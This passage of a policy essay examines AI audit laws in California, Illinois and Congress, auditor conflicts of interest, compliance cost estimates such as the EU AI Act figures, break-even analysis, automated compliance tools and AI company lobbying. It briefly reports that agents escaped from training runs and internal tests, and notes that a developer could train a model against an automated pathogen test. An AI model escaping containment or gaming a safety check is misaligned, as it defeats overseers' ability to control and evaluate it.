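An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The official digest of the final law mentions only the ban during the audit. That leaves a gap, because an auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at a developer after the audit has a reason to be lenient. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer it to the attorney general.

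The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier. The state will designate auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they show they can assess AI risks, employ enough experts and manage conflicts of interest. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the fees don't depend on the result. It must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence. Developers don't have to hire an IVO or have any audit at all.

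Nine days later, Newsom brought the deadlines forward. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires officials to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of January 2028, and open the register by 1 December 2027 instead of January 2029. The register should open a month before Illinois's audit requirement begins. According to Mondaq, the ban on unregistered auditors still takes effect in 2029, so Illinois's first audits will take place before the ban applies.

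The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws, which the state published in November. The experts Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman advised on them, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations resemble the regulatory market that Hadfield helped to devise and that Bova and colleagues modelled. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

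CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke an IVO's licence. The state would also consider having officials assign auditors, one of the four changes in the Gujarat experiment. None of this is binding unless the legislature passes it.

In Congress, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would have gone nearly as far, requiring large developers to retain a federally licensed IVO twice a year.

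| Rules | Must developers buy audits? | Who may sell them? | Who picks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Any competent firm that shares no financial interest with the developer | The developer |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | No | Registered auditors, from 2029 | The company, if it wants an audit |
| California's November recommendations | Yes, throughout development | Licensed IVOs | Possibly the state |
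| June draft in Congress | Yes, twice a year | Licensed IVOs | The developer |

### How much an audit can promise

A register or licence shows who did an audit, but not how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this. At the lower levels, auditors rely mostly on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best of current practice, as the minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to soon reach level 2, where the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and examines the whole company.

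At level 4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, so even a very good audit today can't rule out that the company hid something important. Without labels for these levels, a customer might give the same weight to a week of tests on one chatbot as to a six-month audit inside the company. Akerlof's car buyers faced the same problem, and it would let cheap audits drive out thorough ones.

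Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look beyond the catastrophes that the state laws cover. Their list includes misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. An auditor would compare the company with industry best practice as well as with its own promises. Illinois requires an audit only against the promises, so a developer with a weak framework could get a clean report.

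Audit findings also go out of date. If a developer updates a model every month, an audit of the January version covers one of the twelve versions customers use that year. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion expire when an assumption stops being true. They propose periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as who can stop a release, along with automatic monitoring of the model and new reviews after serious incidents. This would probably cost more than a yearly audit, though software could do some of the monitoring.

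Their safeguards against conflicts of interest start with compulsory disclosure of financial ties. They also want a cooling-off period for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, which would close the gap in AB 1405. A company would be allowed to correct factual errors in a report but not to influence its conclusions. That limit is hard to enforce, since a developer can describe almost any unwelcome judgement as a factual error.

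### Auditors as an interest group

The people best placed to design these rules often stand to gain from them. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sponsored SB 813 and employs one of the paper's listed authors. Eticas, which audits algorithms, supported the bill. Three of the four laboratories that OpenAI hired in November also had staff among the paper's authors. The paper recommends that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, which would bring auditors more customers. (It also warns that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.)

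Auditors would earn rents mainly from having fewer competitors, though, rather than from having more customers. Brundage and colleagues ask for rapid growth in the number of auditors, automated checks wherever feasible, and a body that can punish bad auditors. A group trying to protect its income would be unlikely to ask for all three. The laboratories' staff have also admitted weaknesses in their own position. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers.

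Licensing could still create unintended rents. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger's *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013) found that Americans whose jobs legally required a licence earned about 18 percent more than comparable workers. Optional government certificates had a much smaller effect on pay. Some of the 18 percent may reflect skill that the survey didn't capture, but the comparison is consistent with licences raising pay partly by keeping other people out. California's IVO status is currently optional, like those certificates. The November recommendations would turn it into a licence and require developers to buy from the licence holders.

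Registration fees could keep out small auditors even if no licence were required. California's Senate Committee on Appropriations reported an estimate that the register in a 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 20 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $250,000, which is an eighth of revenue for a specialist firm earning $2 million but trivial for a large accounting firm. With 500 auditors, the fee would be only $10,000. Officials could avoid the problem by charging in proportion to revenue.

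AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants in good standing from some of its independence and reporting rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This is sensible because the board already regulates accountants and the state didn't want to regulate them twice. But specialist laboratories have to meet a new set of rules, while accounting firms can largely follow ones they already know, which might push the market towards the few firms that dominate financial auditing.

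SB 813 lost its most valuable provision for audit sellers before it became law. An early version would have given developers a legal defence against claims for injury or property damage if a state-approved body had certified the model. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

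Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $20 million a year. If certification were a complete defence, it would be worth up to $20 million a year to the developer even if the certifier checked nothing, and certifiers could charge accordingly. Developers would also look for the certifier that asked the fewest questions. The final wording removes most of this danger because a court can consider the quality of the audit, and it still leaves developers some reason to buy a careful one.

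One of the November recommendations would have California add a surcharge to the fees that developers pay auditors and use the money for CalCompute, a public computing service. A 10 percent surcharge on a $10 million audit would raise $1 million. The surcharge is a transfer, so it wouldn't waste resources by itself. But it would make voluntary audits more expensive, which is counterproductive if audits prevent harm, and it would give officials a reason to tolerate high prices. An ordinary tax on developers' revenue could fund CalCompute without either problem.

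Audited companies may gain influence too. SB 813 requires working groups on the criteria for auditors, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know things that officials don't, but they will help decide who is qualified to inspect their employers.

### Certificates with nothing behind them

Unregulated auditors can be worse than expensive ones. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors, and it told the public that it rechecked those sites every year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The company paid $200,000 to settle. An earlier study by the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dishonest sites had the most to gain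 from a seal, and TRUSTe didn't keep them out.

The regulator pursued TRUSTe under ordinary consumer protection law, without requiring privacy certifiers to hold a licence. Regulators can therefore punish false certification without restricting who may sell certificates. But the alleged failures went on for about seven years, and the $200,000 TRUSTe paid was less than $200 for each missed check. In a similar AI case, the New York City auditor passed hiring tools despite missing data on most applicants.

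California's register is a reasonable response to this kind of case. It lets anyone who meets the independence rules sell audits, lets the public report an auditor's misconduct, and provides a way to remove auditors who cheat. A strict licence would add a check on competence, which matters more for a test of bioweapon safeguards than for a review of paperwork. The state could therefore require licences only for the most dangerous kinds of testing.

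Public money could also hold down rents. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The think tank's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. A single fund that bought most of the audits could bargain over prices. If two firms tried to charge $3 million for $1 million of work, the fund could offer a third firm a long contract and help it start up, which no individual developer has much reason to do.

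New York is trying public testing instead. Governor Kathy Hochul has launched a state programme in which more than 80 scientists will test advanced AI systems on computers from a $500 million public-private partnership, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. Its researchers don't depend on developers for fees or repeat work. But they can study only what companies release to the public, so they couldn't have inspected the training runs and internal tests from which agents escaped this year. To inspect those, the state would need a legal right of access or would have to rely on the private auditors whom developers let in.

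## Estimating the costs and benefits of a mandate

Public testers and private auditors both cost money, so a legislator choosing between them, or choosing neither, needs some idea of their benefits. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 will cost developers, or of how much harm these laws will prevent. Estimates do exist for two related sets of rules: the EU's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that grades students, and California's rules on privacy audits and automated decisions. In both cases, the estimates depend heavily on what the estimators chose to count.

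### Eight steps

Suppose a law requires a developer to do $20 million of safety testing a year. An economist would work out whether the law is worth having in roughly this order:

1. Set the baseline. If the developer would have spent $12 million on the same tests without the law, that spending belongs in the baseline. So does any growth the developer had planned.
2. Count only the added work, which here is $8 million. The same subtraction applies to the benefits.
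3. Separate resource costs from transfers. If $2 million of the $8 million is rent for the auditor, the resource cost is $6 million. Then add what the government spends. O’Keefe and Frazier mention a standards board for children's chatbots, proposed in an early version of a California bill, that would have cost the state $7.5 million to $15 million a year.
4. Add the cost of delay, which can exceed the cost of the paperwork. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 finding that the average environmental impact statement for an American federal project took 1,675 days. Preparing one cost between $250,000 and $2 million, which is probably trivial beside the cost of waiting four and a half years for a bridge.
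5. Estimate the harm avoided, which is the expected harm without the law minus the expected harm with it.
6. Discount future amounts, because money today is worth more than the same sum later. If $200 million spent now prevents $300 million of harm in ten years, that harm is worth $223 million today at a discount rate of 3 percent but only $153 million at 7 percent. The law passes at the first rate and fails at the second.
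7. Show who bears the cost and who gets the benefit. A total can hide a rule that ruins ten small firms.
8. Vary the assumptions, and report which ones change the answer.

### Where 17 percent and €400,000 came from

Two figures for the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act have circulated since 2021. One is a 17 percent increase in the cost of AI, and the other is €400,000 for a small company. Both come from a study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies.

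*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimates the yearly cost of meeting five planned requirements for a hypothetical average AI product that cost €170,000 to develop. The requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight and robustness. The study used a German government cost model to estimate how long each compliance task would take. The total was about 343 hours, or €10,977 of labour at €32 an hour. Extra data, security tests and a fifth of a staff position brought the yearly cost to €29,277, or 17 percent of the development cost.

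That was the cost for a firm not already doing any of this work. Renda and colleagues then adjusted for existing practice, assuming that firms in data-heavy industries were better prepared, that the others would catch up over time, and that preparation could save at most half the cost. This lowered the estimated cost in 2025 by 36 percent, to €18,629, or 11 percent of the product's development cost. They also assumed that only 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk and have to comply.

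The €400,000 is the cost of a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, checking and updating a product, with an outside audit every year. The figures came mainly from interviews with an expert in health software at Philips, who described a firm of 100 employees launching one medical device. Setting up the system and getting the product through its first assessment would cost €193,000 to €330,050. Maintaining the system would cost €71,400 a year, mostly for one full-time employee. The upper figure plus the first year's maintenance comes to €401,450. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the study's workshop considered these estimates the most realistic.

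A firm that already had such a system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and launch the product. Renda and colleagues also added the full €71,400 of upkeep for these firms, although they noted that the firms already pay for most of that work. Their estimate for these firms is therefore probably too high.

Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* announced a report from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposed act. It said that a typical small or mid-sized firm that "deploys" a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. But as CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) pointed out, the requirement for a quality system applies to companies that provide high-risk systems, so a school that buys grading software wouldn't need one.

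CEPS suspected that the €31 billion came from applying 17 percent to all forecast AI investment. The study's yearly figures for the EU support this. They add up very differently depending on which rows one chooses:

| What the total covers (EU, 2021–2025, higher market forecast) | Total |
|---|---|
| Every AI system, at firms that do none of the work already | €31.3 billion |
| Every AI system, minus work that firms do anyway | €24.2 billion |
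| The 10 percent of systems assumed to be high-risk, minus work that firms do anyway | €2.4 billion |
| The same 10 percent, plus certification by an outside body | €4.4 billion |

The figure in the first row is about 13 times the one in the third. Mueller's figure would be right for a law that covered every AI system and applied only to firms that had never checked their products. But the 10 percent is a guess, and the Commission expected between 5 and 15 percent.

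Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, found a further source of confusion. The Commission published its own impact assessment alongside the study, and it left out some categories of cost that the study had included. They argued that readers must treat the two documents as separate sources, which Mueller's report had not done. One of the missing items was the quality system. Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had one, so including it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). That is plausible for a maker of medical scanners, but less so for a five-person startup that sells recruitment software. (Haataja runs a company that sells AI governance tools.)

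The original figures kept circulating after the corrections. In 2023 DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, cited the study for a cost of about €300,000 at a 50-person firm. COCIR's *Joint industry statement on the AI Omnibus* attributes a figure of €319,000 to the Commission's impact assessment, but it matches the study's upper estimate for a 50-person firm with no quality system. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) still repeats both "up to 17%" and €400,000. Readers who see "up to" will rarely learn that the upper limit applies to a company starting from nothing.

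### What the study left out

Mueller's estimate needs correcting, but the lower figures from Renda and colleagues also omit real costs. They exclude outside legal advice. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that waiting for certification delays a product's launch, but did not estimate what the delay would cost. Most of the experts at their workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling the wage for in-house hours and extra staff would raise the 17 percent figure to 31 percent.

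The method also omits the benefits lost when companies abandon products. Some companies told the researchers that they might stop making regulated products to avoid the expense, and the study notes that this would lower the total cost of compliance. If a startup abandons a tool that would have spotted tumours earlier, the total falls by the few hundred thousand euros that certification would have cost, but the loss to patients isn't counted.

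The study is more useful for showing how the burden varies with firm size. For most set-up and audit costs, Renda and colleagues treated half as fixed. A firm of 50 people without a quality system would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, about four-fifths of what a firm of 100 would pay, so its cost per employee would be about 60 percent higher.

Mueller also disputed the baseline. The Commission told Tech Monitor that companies would have to make their systems robust and accurate anyway to sell them in competitive markets. Mueller replied that this "undermines the need for the law". A spokesperson answered that the public's safety and rights couldn't depend on companies' goodwill. Mueller has a point, because an estimate that excludes the cost of work companies already do must also exclude its benefits. But he is wrong to treat all companies alike. If nine firms in ten already test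 their systems properly, the law adds little to those firms' costs, and all its benefits come from changing what the tenth firm does.

The study doesn't estimate the monetary value of the harm avoided, so it can't show whether the act's benefits exceed its costs under either estimate. It was also published in 2021, before the EU added rules for general-purpose models, and its example of a €170,000 product is very different from a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

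### California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency estimated both the costs and the benefits of its rules, which require some businesses to have cybersecurity audits, assess privacy risks, and give people rights over automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. In 2024 the agency put the direct cost to businesses at about $3.5 billion in the first year. In 2025 it narrowed the rules and lowered that estimate to about $1.2 billion.

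The cost fell mainly because the rules covered less. For example, the revised rules on automated decisions apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Covering less should also reduce the benefits, so comparing the new cost with the old benefit would overstate the rules' net benefit.

The agency counted as benefits the cybercrime losses that the rules would prevent, which it estimated at about $1.5 billion in the first year and about $66 billion in 2036. Cybercrime losses are sensible to count because victims report them in dollars, but the estimate grows by about half every year. If the benefit grew by 10 percent a year instead, it would reach about $3.5 billion in 2036. That could still exceed the yearly cost, which should fall after the first year, but by a much smaller margin. The estimate is also of little use for valuing the automated-decision rules,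 because a person whom software unfairly rejects for a job hasn't suffered a cybercrime.

### A break-even case

Unlike cybercrime, AI disasters have no record of past losses from which to estimate how much harm a rule would prevent. Analysts can instead use break-even analysis to calculate how much harm the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost.

Suppose a law makes ten developers each do $20 million of extra safety work a year, all of it a resource cost, for a total of $200 million. If the law is meant to prevent a $100 billion disaster, it breaks even by cutting the yearly probability of that disaster by 0.2 percentage points, because 0.2 percent of $100 billion is $200 million. If the harm is $1 billion, the cut has to be 20 percentage points.

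An expense of $20 million would be small for a developer with $1 billion in yearly costs, as in the earlier example. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) claims that compliance would be a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model, but gives no estimate.

Suppose the extra work delays the year's new products by two weeks, and those products are worth $10 billion a year to users. Two weeks is 1/26 of a year, so users lose about $385 million. The total cost rises to about $585 million.

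| Size of the harm | Cut in yearly probability needed, safety work only | With a two-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.2 points | 0.58 points |
| $10 billion | 2 points | 5.8 points |
| $1 billion | 20 points | 58 points |

The delay costs almost twice as much as the safety work but does not appear in the developers' compliance budgets. An estimate based only on those budgets would understate the rule's cost by almost two-thirds.

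But $385 million is too high if users already have an older version. If last year's products give them $7 billion of the $10 billion, a two-week delay costs only two weeks of the remaining $3 billion, or $115 million. That brings the total to $315 million, and the rule must cut the probability of the $100 billion disaster by about 0.32 percentage points to break even. If auditors can work while the developer finishes its own tests, there may be no delay. Lawmakers could reduce the cost of a mandate more by letting auditors start early than by trimming the audit.

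Delaying research is different from delaying the release of a finished product. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that can take computing power for safety work either from its customers or from research on more capable models. Slowing that research delays both better models and the computing power that the lab could give customers once the research is finished. If the lab can't use that computing power for customers, slowing the research becomes the less harmful choice.

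The last row of the break-even table matters because the state laws set the threshold for a catastrophe at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. American agencies value a prevented death at roughly $10 million or somewhat more. At $10 million per death, an accident that killed 50 people would cause $500 million in harm, and the $200 million rule would have to cut its yearly probability by 40 percentage points to break even. A rule this expensive is worthwhile only if it prevents disasters far larger than the legal minimum, or also prevents many smaller harms.

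### Unknown probabilities

A break-even figure is useful only if somebody can judge whether the rule could reach it. The rule can't reduce the probability of a disaster by more than its starting value. For the $100 billion disaster, the table below shows how much of the risk the rule would have to remove to break even.

| Yearly probability without the rule | Safety work only | With a two-week delay |
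|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% of the risk | 12% of the risk |
| 1% | 20% of the risk | 58% of the risk |
| 0.5% | 40% of the risk | Impossible |
| 0.1% | Impossible | Impossible |

Serious people hold views matching every row. Someone who puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 5 percent should support the rule even if audits are mediocre, while someone who puts it at 0.1 percent should oppose the rule even if audits are perfect, unless the rule can be made cheaper or the disaster would be bigger than assumed.

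The calculation is still useful because legislators have to vote, and a vote for the rule implies that its benefit exceeds $585 million, whether or not anyone has written the number down. The calculation also shows people what they disagree about. If two legislators both think audits would remove a third of the risk, they can focus on the starting probability instead of arguing about audits.

The starting probability of catastrophe also affects how much service customers give up for each percentage point of reduced risk. In Gan's main example, customers give up services worth about two months of normal use over an 18-month period, and the probability falls from 75 to 51 percent. That is less than three days of service per point. If the probability starts at 25 percent, the same sacrifice lowers it to 14 percent, which is nearly six days per point. Both starting probabilities are assumptions,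 as in Gan's model of racing labs.

The other unknown, the share of the risk that audits remove, is easier to study. A regulator could count how many planted faults the auditors find, as in David Rahman's proposal. If they found one in ten, audits would seem unlikely to remove 20 percent or more of the risk, as some rows of the table require.

### Losses too large to multiply

Cost-benefit calculations become unreliable when the possible loss is human extinction. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe makes the severity of the risk appear infinite. If the loss is infinite, any rule that makes it even slightly less likely is worth any cost. The same reasoning justifies the opposite rule if someone can describe a way that slower AI development leaves humanity open to a different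 catastrophe.

Assigning extinction a huge but finite dollar value doesn't help much, because nobody could ever tell whether an audit had reduced the risk by the small amount needed to justify the rule. Suppose the death of all eight billion people counts as a loss of $1 million each, or $8 quadrillion. The $585 million rule is then worth its cost if it cuts the yearly probability of extinction by about one in 14 million.

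*Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests avoiding the problem by borrowing a standard from British safety regulation, which requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until the next step would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. For example, a developer would have to spend $5 million to halve the remaining danger, but wouldn't have to close for a year to remove a thousandth of it.

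This standard focuses on the next available safeguard, whose price and effect engineers can often estimate, rather than on the total value of civilisation. It still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as gross. It works better for choosing safeguards than for deciding whether a dangerous model should exist, since a company can meet the standard and still leave a large risk in place.

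### Benefits in other places

Illinois has about one in 650 of the world's people, so its residents would bear about $155 million of a $100 billion disaster that fell evenly on everyone. A legislator who weighed only that loss against the cost of a $200 million rule would reject the rule, even if it were certain to prevent the disaster. But most of the $200 million would also fall outside Illinois, because the leading developers are elsewhere. A state that counts only its own residents can therefore reject a good rule, or impose a bad one whose costs fall in California.

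The problem is worse for a country that developers could leave. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on AI regulation in Britain, warns that rules that are too strict and broad might deny British citizens the benefits of AI without much reducing global risk. For example, if a developer withheld a product worth £500 million a year to British users, they would lose that benefit, but a terrorist abroad could still use the model. The paper also warns that doing nothing could leave British citizens exposed to harm, with few tools to defend them. It recommends aligning British rules with international commitments and the EU's requirements, which would give developers less reason to leave Britain.

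An estimate should give two totals, one for everyone and one for the jurisdiction's residents. If a rule's benefits exceed its costs only in the first total, that is an argument for a national law or a treaty, not evidence that the rule is useless.

### Reports nobody reads

The value of a mandate also depends on how many of the safety findings developers and officials act on. Suppose that if they acted on every finding, the $200 million of safety work would cut the probability of a $100 billion disaster by 1 percentage point, an expected benefit of $1 billion. If they act on only one finding in four, the benefit is $250 million, just $50 million more than the cost.

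Suppose the state then spends $5 million on engineers who read the reports and press developers to fix the problems they find, and the share rises to one in two. The benefit doubles to $500 million. In this example, the cheapest part of the system adds the most value, and it is also the easiest for a legislature to forget to fund. New York City's hiring-software law has produced audits but few visible consequences, so more reports there would add costs without adding much safety.

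Compliance effort should also match the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at the governor's request, recommends obligations that are proportionate to the risk and within the means of the organisations that bear them. A useful test is whether each required document could change a decision. If it couldn't, its whole cost is a loss.

### When software does the compliance work

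The costs in these examples will fall if AI systems automate compliance work, as O'Keefe and Frazier expect. They place themselves on opposite sides of the argument over AI regulation, but both expect AI systems to attack other models to find weaknesses, run safety evaluations, monitor for incidents and file reports. Forecasts of compliance costs have been too high before. O'Keefe and Frazier mention the Clean Power Plan, an American rule on power stations, whose expected cost dropped largely because renewable energy became cheaper.

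They propose that lawmakers write this prospect into the law with an "automatability trigger", which would delay a rule until software can do most of the work of complying. Their sample bill would fine anyone who exported, without permission, a model that greatly helps an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. At present, finding out whether a model can do this takes human experts, whom small developers may not be able to afford. The law would therefore take effect only after the US Secretary of Commerce had found a tool that met several conditions:

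- It wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of harmless models and misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones.
- It costs no more than $10,000 per model.
- Every regulated company can buy it on fair terms.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily check.

The numbers are illustrative. A size threshold spares small firms and leaves the cost for large ones unchanged, while a trigger limits the cost for firms of every size. A trigger could therefore cover a small company with a dangerous model without bankrupting it. It would also give software companies reason to expect a market for compliance tools. Haataja and Bryson (2022), in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act and How We Could Make It Even Better*, similarly expect such tools to help small firms more than advice from officials would, though Haataja's company stands to gain from that view.

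Waiting can be harmful, however, because dangerous models may arrive before the tool does, as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge. Suppose the $200 million rule would prevent $300 million of expected harm a year. Waiting a year for cheaper software saves $200 million but allows $300 million of expected harm, a net loss of $100 million. If the rule would prevent only $100 million of harm, waiting produces a net gain of $100 million. A trigger therefore makes sense only for rules that aren't yet worth their cost.

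If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, an automated checker that wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will raise about ten false alarms for every real one. People would have to investigate every alarm, which would bring back some of the cost. Missed dangers are worse, and Marino and Lane likewise think the checker's worst mistake is to clear a system that breaks the rules. To avoid it, the checker needs complete, current and verified information about the system. They call verifying information from outside suppliers an open problem, and the same problem would arise with a developer that wanted to mislead the checker.

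Some compliance costs can't be automated. O'Keefe and Frazier list waiting periods set by law and tasks that inherently need people, such as some kinds of adversarial testing. In the break-even case, software that cut the safety work from $200 million to $50 million would still leave the $385 million cost of delay, for a total of $435 million. Software that also cut the delay from two weeks to two days would reduce the total to about $105 million. But if the law imposed a six-month wait before release, users would lose up to $5 billion a year, and better software wouldn't reduce that loss.

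Lawmakers would also struggle to measure how much a tool saves, and a tool that satisfied the Secretary in a trial might work poorly for a developer with unusual systems. O'Keefe and Frazier add that a malicious developer could use an automated pathogen test as a training signal, improving its model until the test reported success.

The savings might not reach developers either. If one company owned the only approved tool, it could charge almost as much as the human work the tool replaced and keep most of the saving as rent. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators give approved tools a special legal status only when several sellers offer them.

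## What AI companies have lobbied for

Whether a compliance rule produces savings or rents depends on its wording, which AI companies have been trying to influence since 2023. Different companies have asked for strict rules, lighter rules, and a federal law that would stop states from making their own rules, and OpenAI has asked for all three.

### A licence and a veto

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence from companies that broke its safety standards. He also asked for independent audits and rules that wouldn't slow down startups or open-source projects.

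A month later, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to weaken the draft AI Act, arguing that its general-purpose models weren't high-risk in themselves. The EU was months from agreeing on its law, whereas OpenAI had asked for strict rules in the US, where Congress had no comparable bill close to passing.

California's SB 1047 divided the industry in 2024. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to guard against catastrophic misuse, keep the ability to shut a model down, and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI said such rules should be federal, and Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company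 xAI, supported the bill.

Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047 and got many of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Amodei later wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had mixed feelings about it because legislators who write detailed requirements too early can easily miss the main dangers.

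The bill exempted developers that couldn't spend $100 million on a model, yet three of the largest developers still opposed it. Their opposition counts against the simplest version of the regulatory capture theory, in which large companies welcome any rule that small ones can't afford to follow.

### Spending to block or weaken rules

An industry can also capture policy by keeping rules weak. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this "corrosive capture" to distinguish it from capture that keeps competitors out. In AI, far more money has openly gone into resisting state laws than into promoting them.

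In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures, in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Congressional Republicans then proposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposed it but was open to a national standard replacing state rules later, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes the House draft of June 2026 as an attempt to make the trade more acceptable by pairing a three-year freeze with compulsory audits.

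Supporters of a lighter approach also put money into elections:

| Group | Main known backers | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | $125 million raised in 2025 | A single national policy in place of differing state laws |
| Meta's political committees | Meta | $65 million, of which Meta later withdrew $25 million | Candidates friendly to the AI industry |
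| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | Candidates who favour AI safeguards |

Leading the Future raised six times as much in one year as Anthropic gave to the other side. But fundraising totals can overstate spending. Meta took back nearly 40 percent of its contribution before the November elections, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He also quotes an observer who thinks groups opposed to regulation have spent much less than they advertised.

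OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying grew from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though that covered issues ranging from privacy to taxes.

The effect of this spending is hard to determine. Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. The act still became law, but with much smaller fines than Bores had proposed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the toughest bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice had become law. This pattern suggests that lobbying had some influence, but legislators' doubts about untested rules could also explain it.

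### When support came

The developers' support for state laws grew as the laws became more likely to pass. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, days before the legislature passed it. In August, OpenAI had instead asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed up to federal testing or the EU's code of practice. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, now lists SB 53 among the laws the company has supported (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Both companies welcomed New York's RAISE Act when the governor signed it in December 2025, although Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had criticised an earlier version as too broad.

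Their support for Illinois's SB 315 came early enough to matter, but OpenAI's support for California's two audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, came too late. Lehane announced it on 9 September 2026, after both bills had passed the legislature, and Newsom signed them the same day. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI hadn't previously endorsed some of the bills it was now backing, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI's abilities. That may be true, but an endorsement made before the outcome is clear is better evidence of what a company wants.

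### National rules on the companies' terms

OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans for federal law within a week of each other in June 2026. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a national framework based on the state laws, a stronger federal testing centre (CAISI) and preparations for AI-related emergencies. But Altman opposed requiring government approval before a model's release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026), although three years earlier he had wanted an agency that could take away a developer's licence.

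The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the most important duties in OpenAI's blueprint depend on earlier steps that the blueprint doesn't state. For example, a law can't require comparable safety reports until somebody has decided how to measure the dangers.

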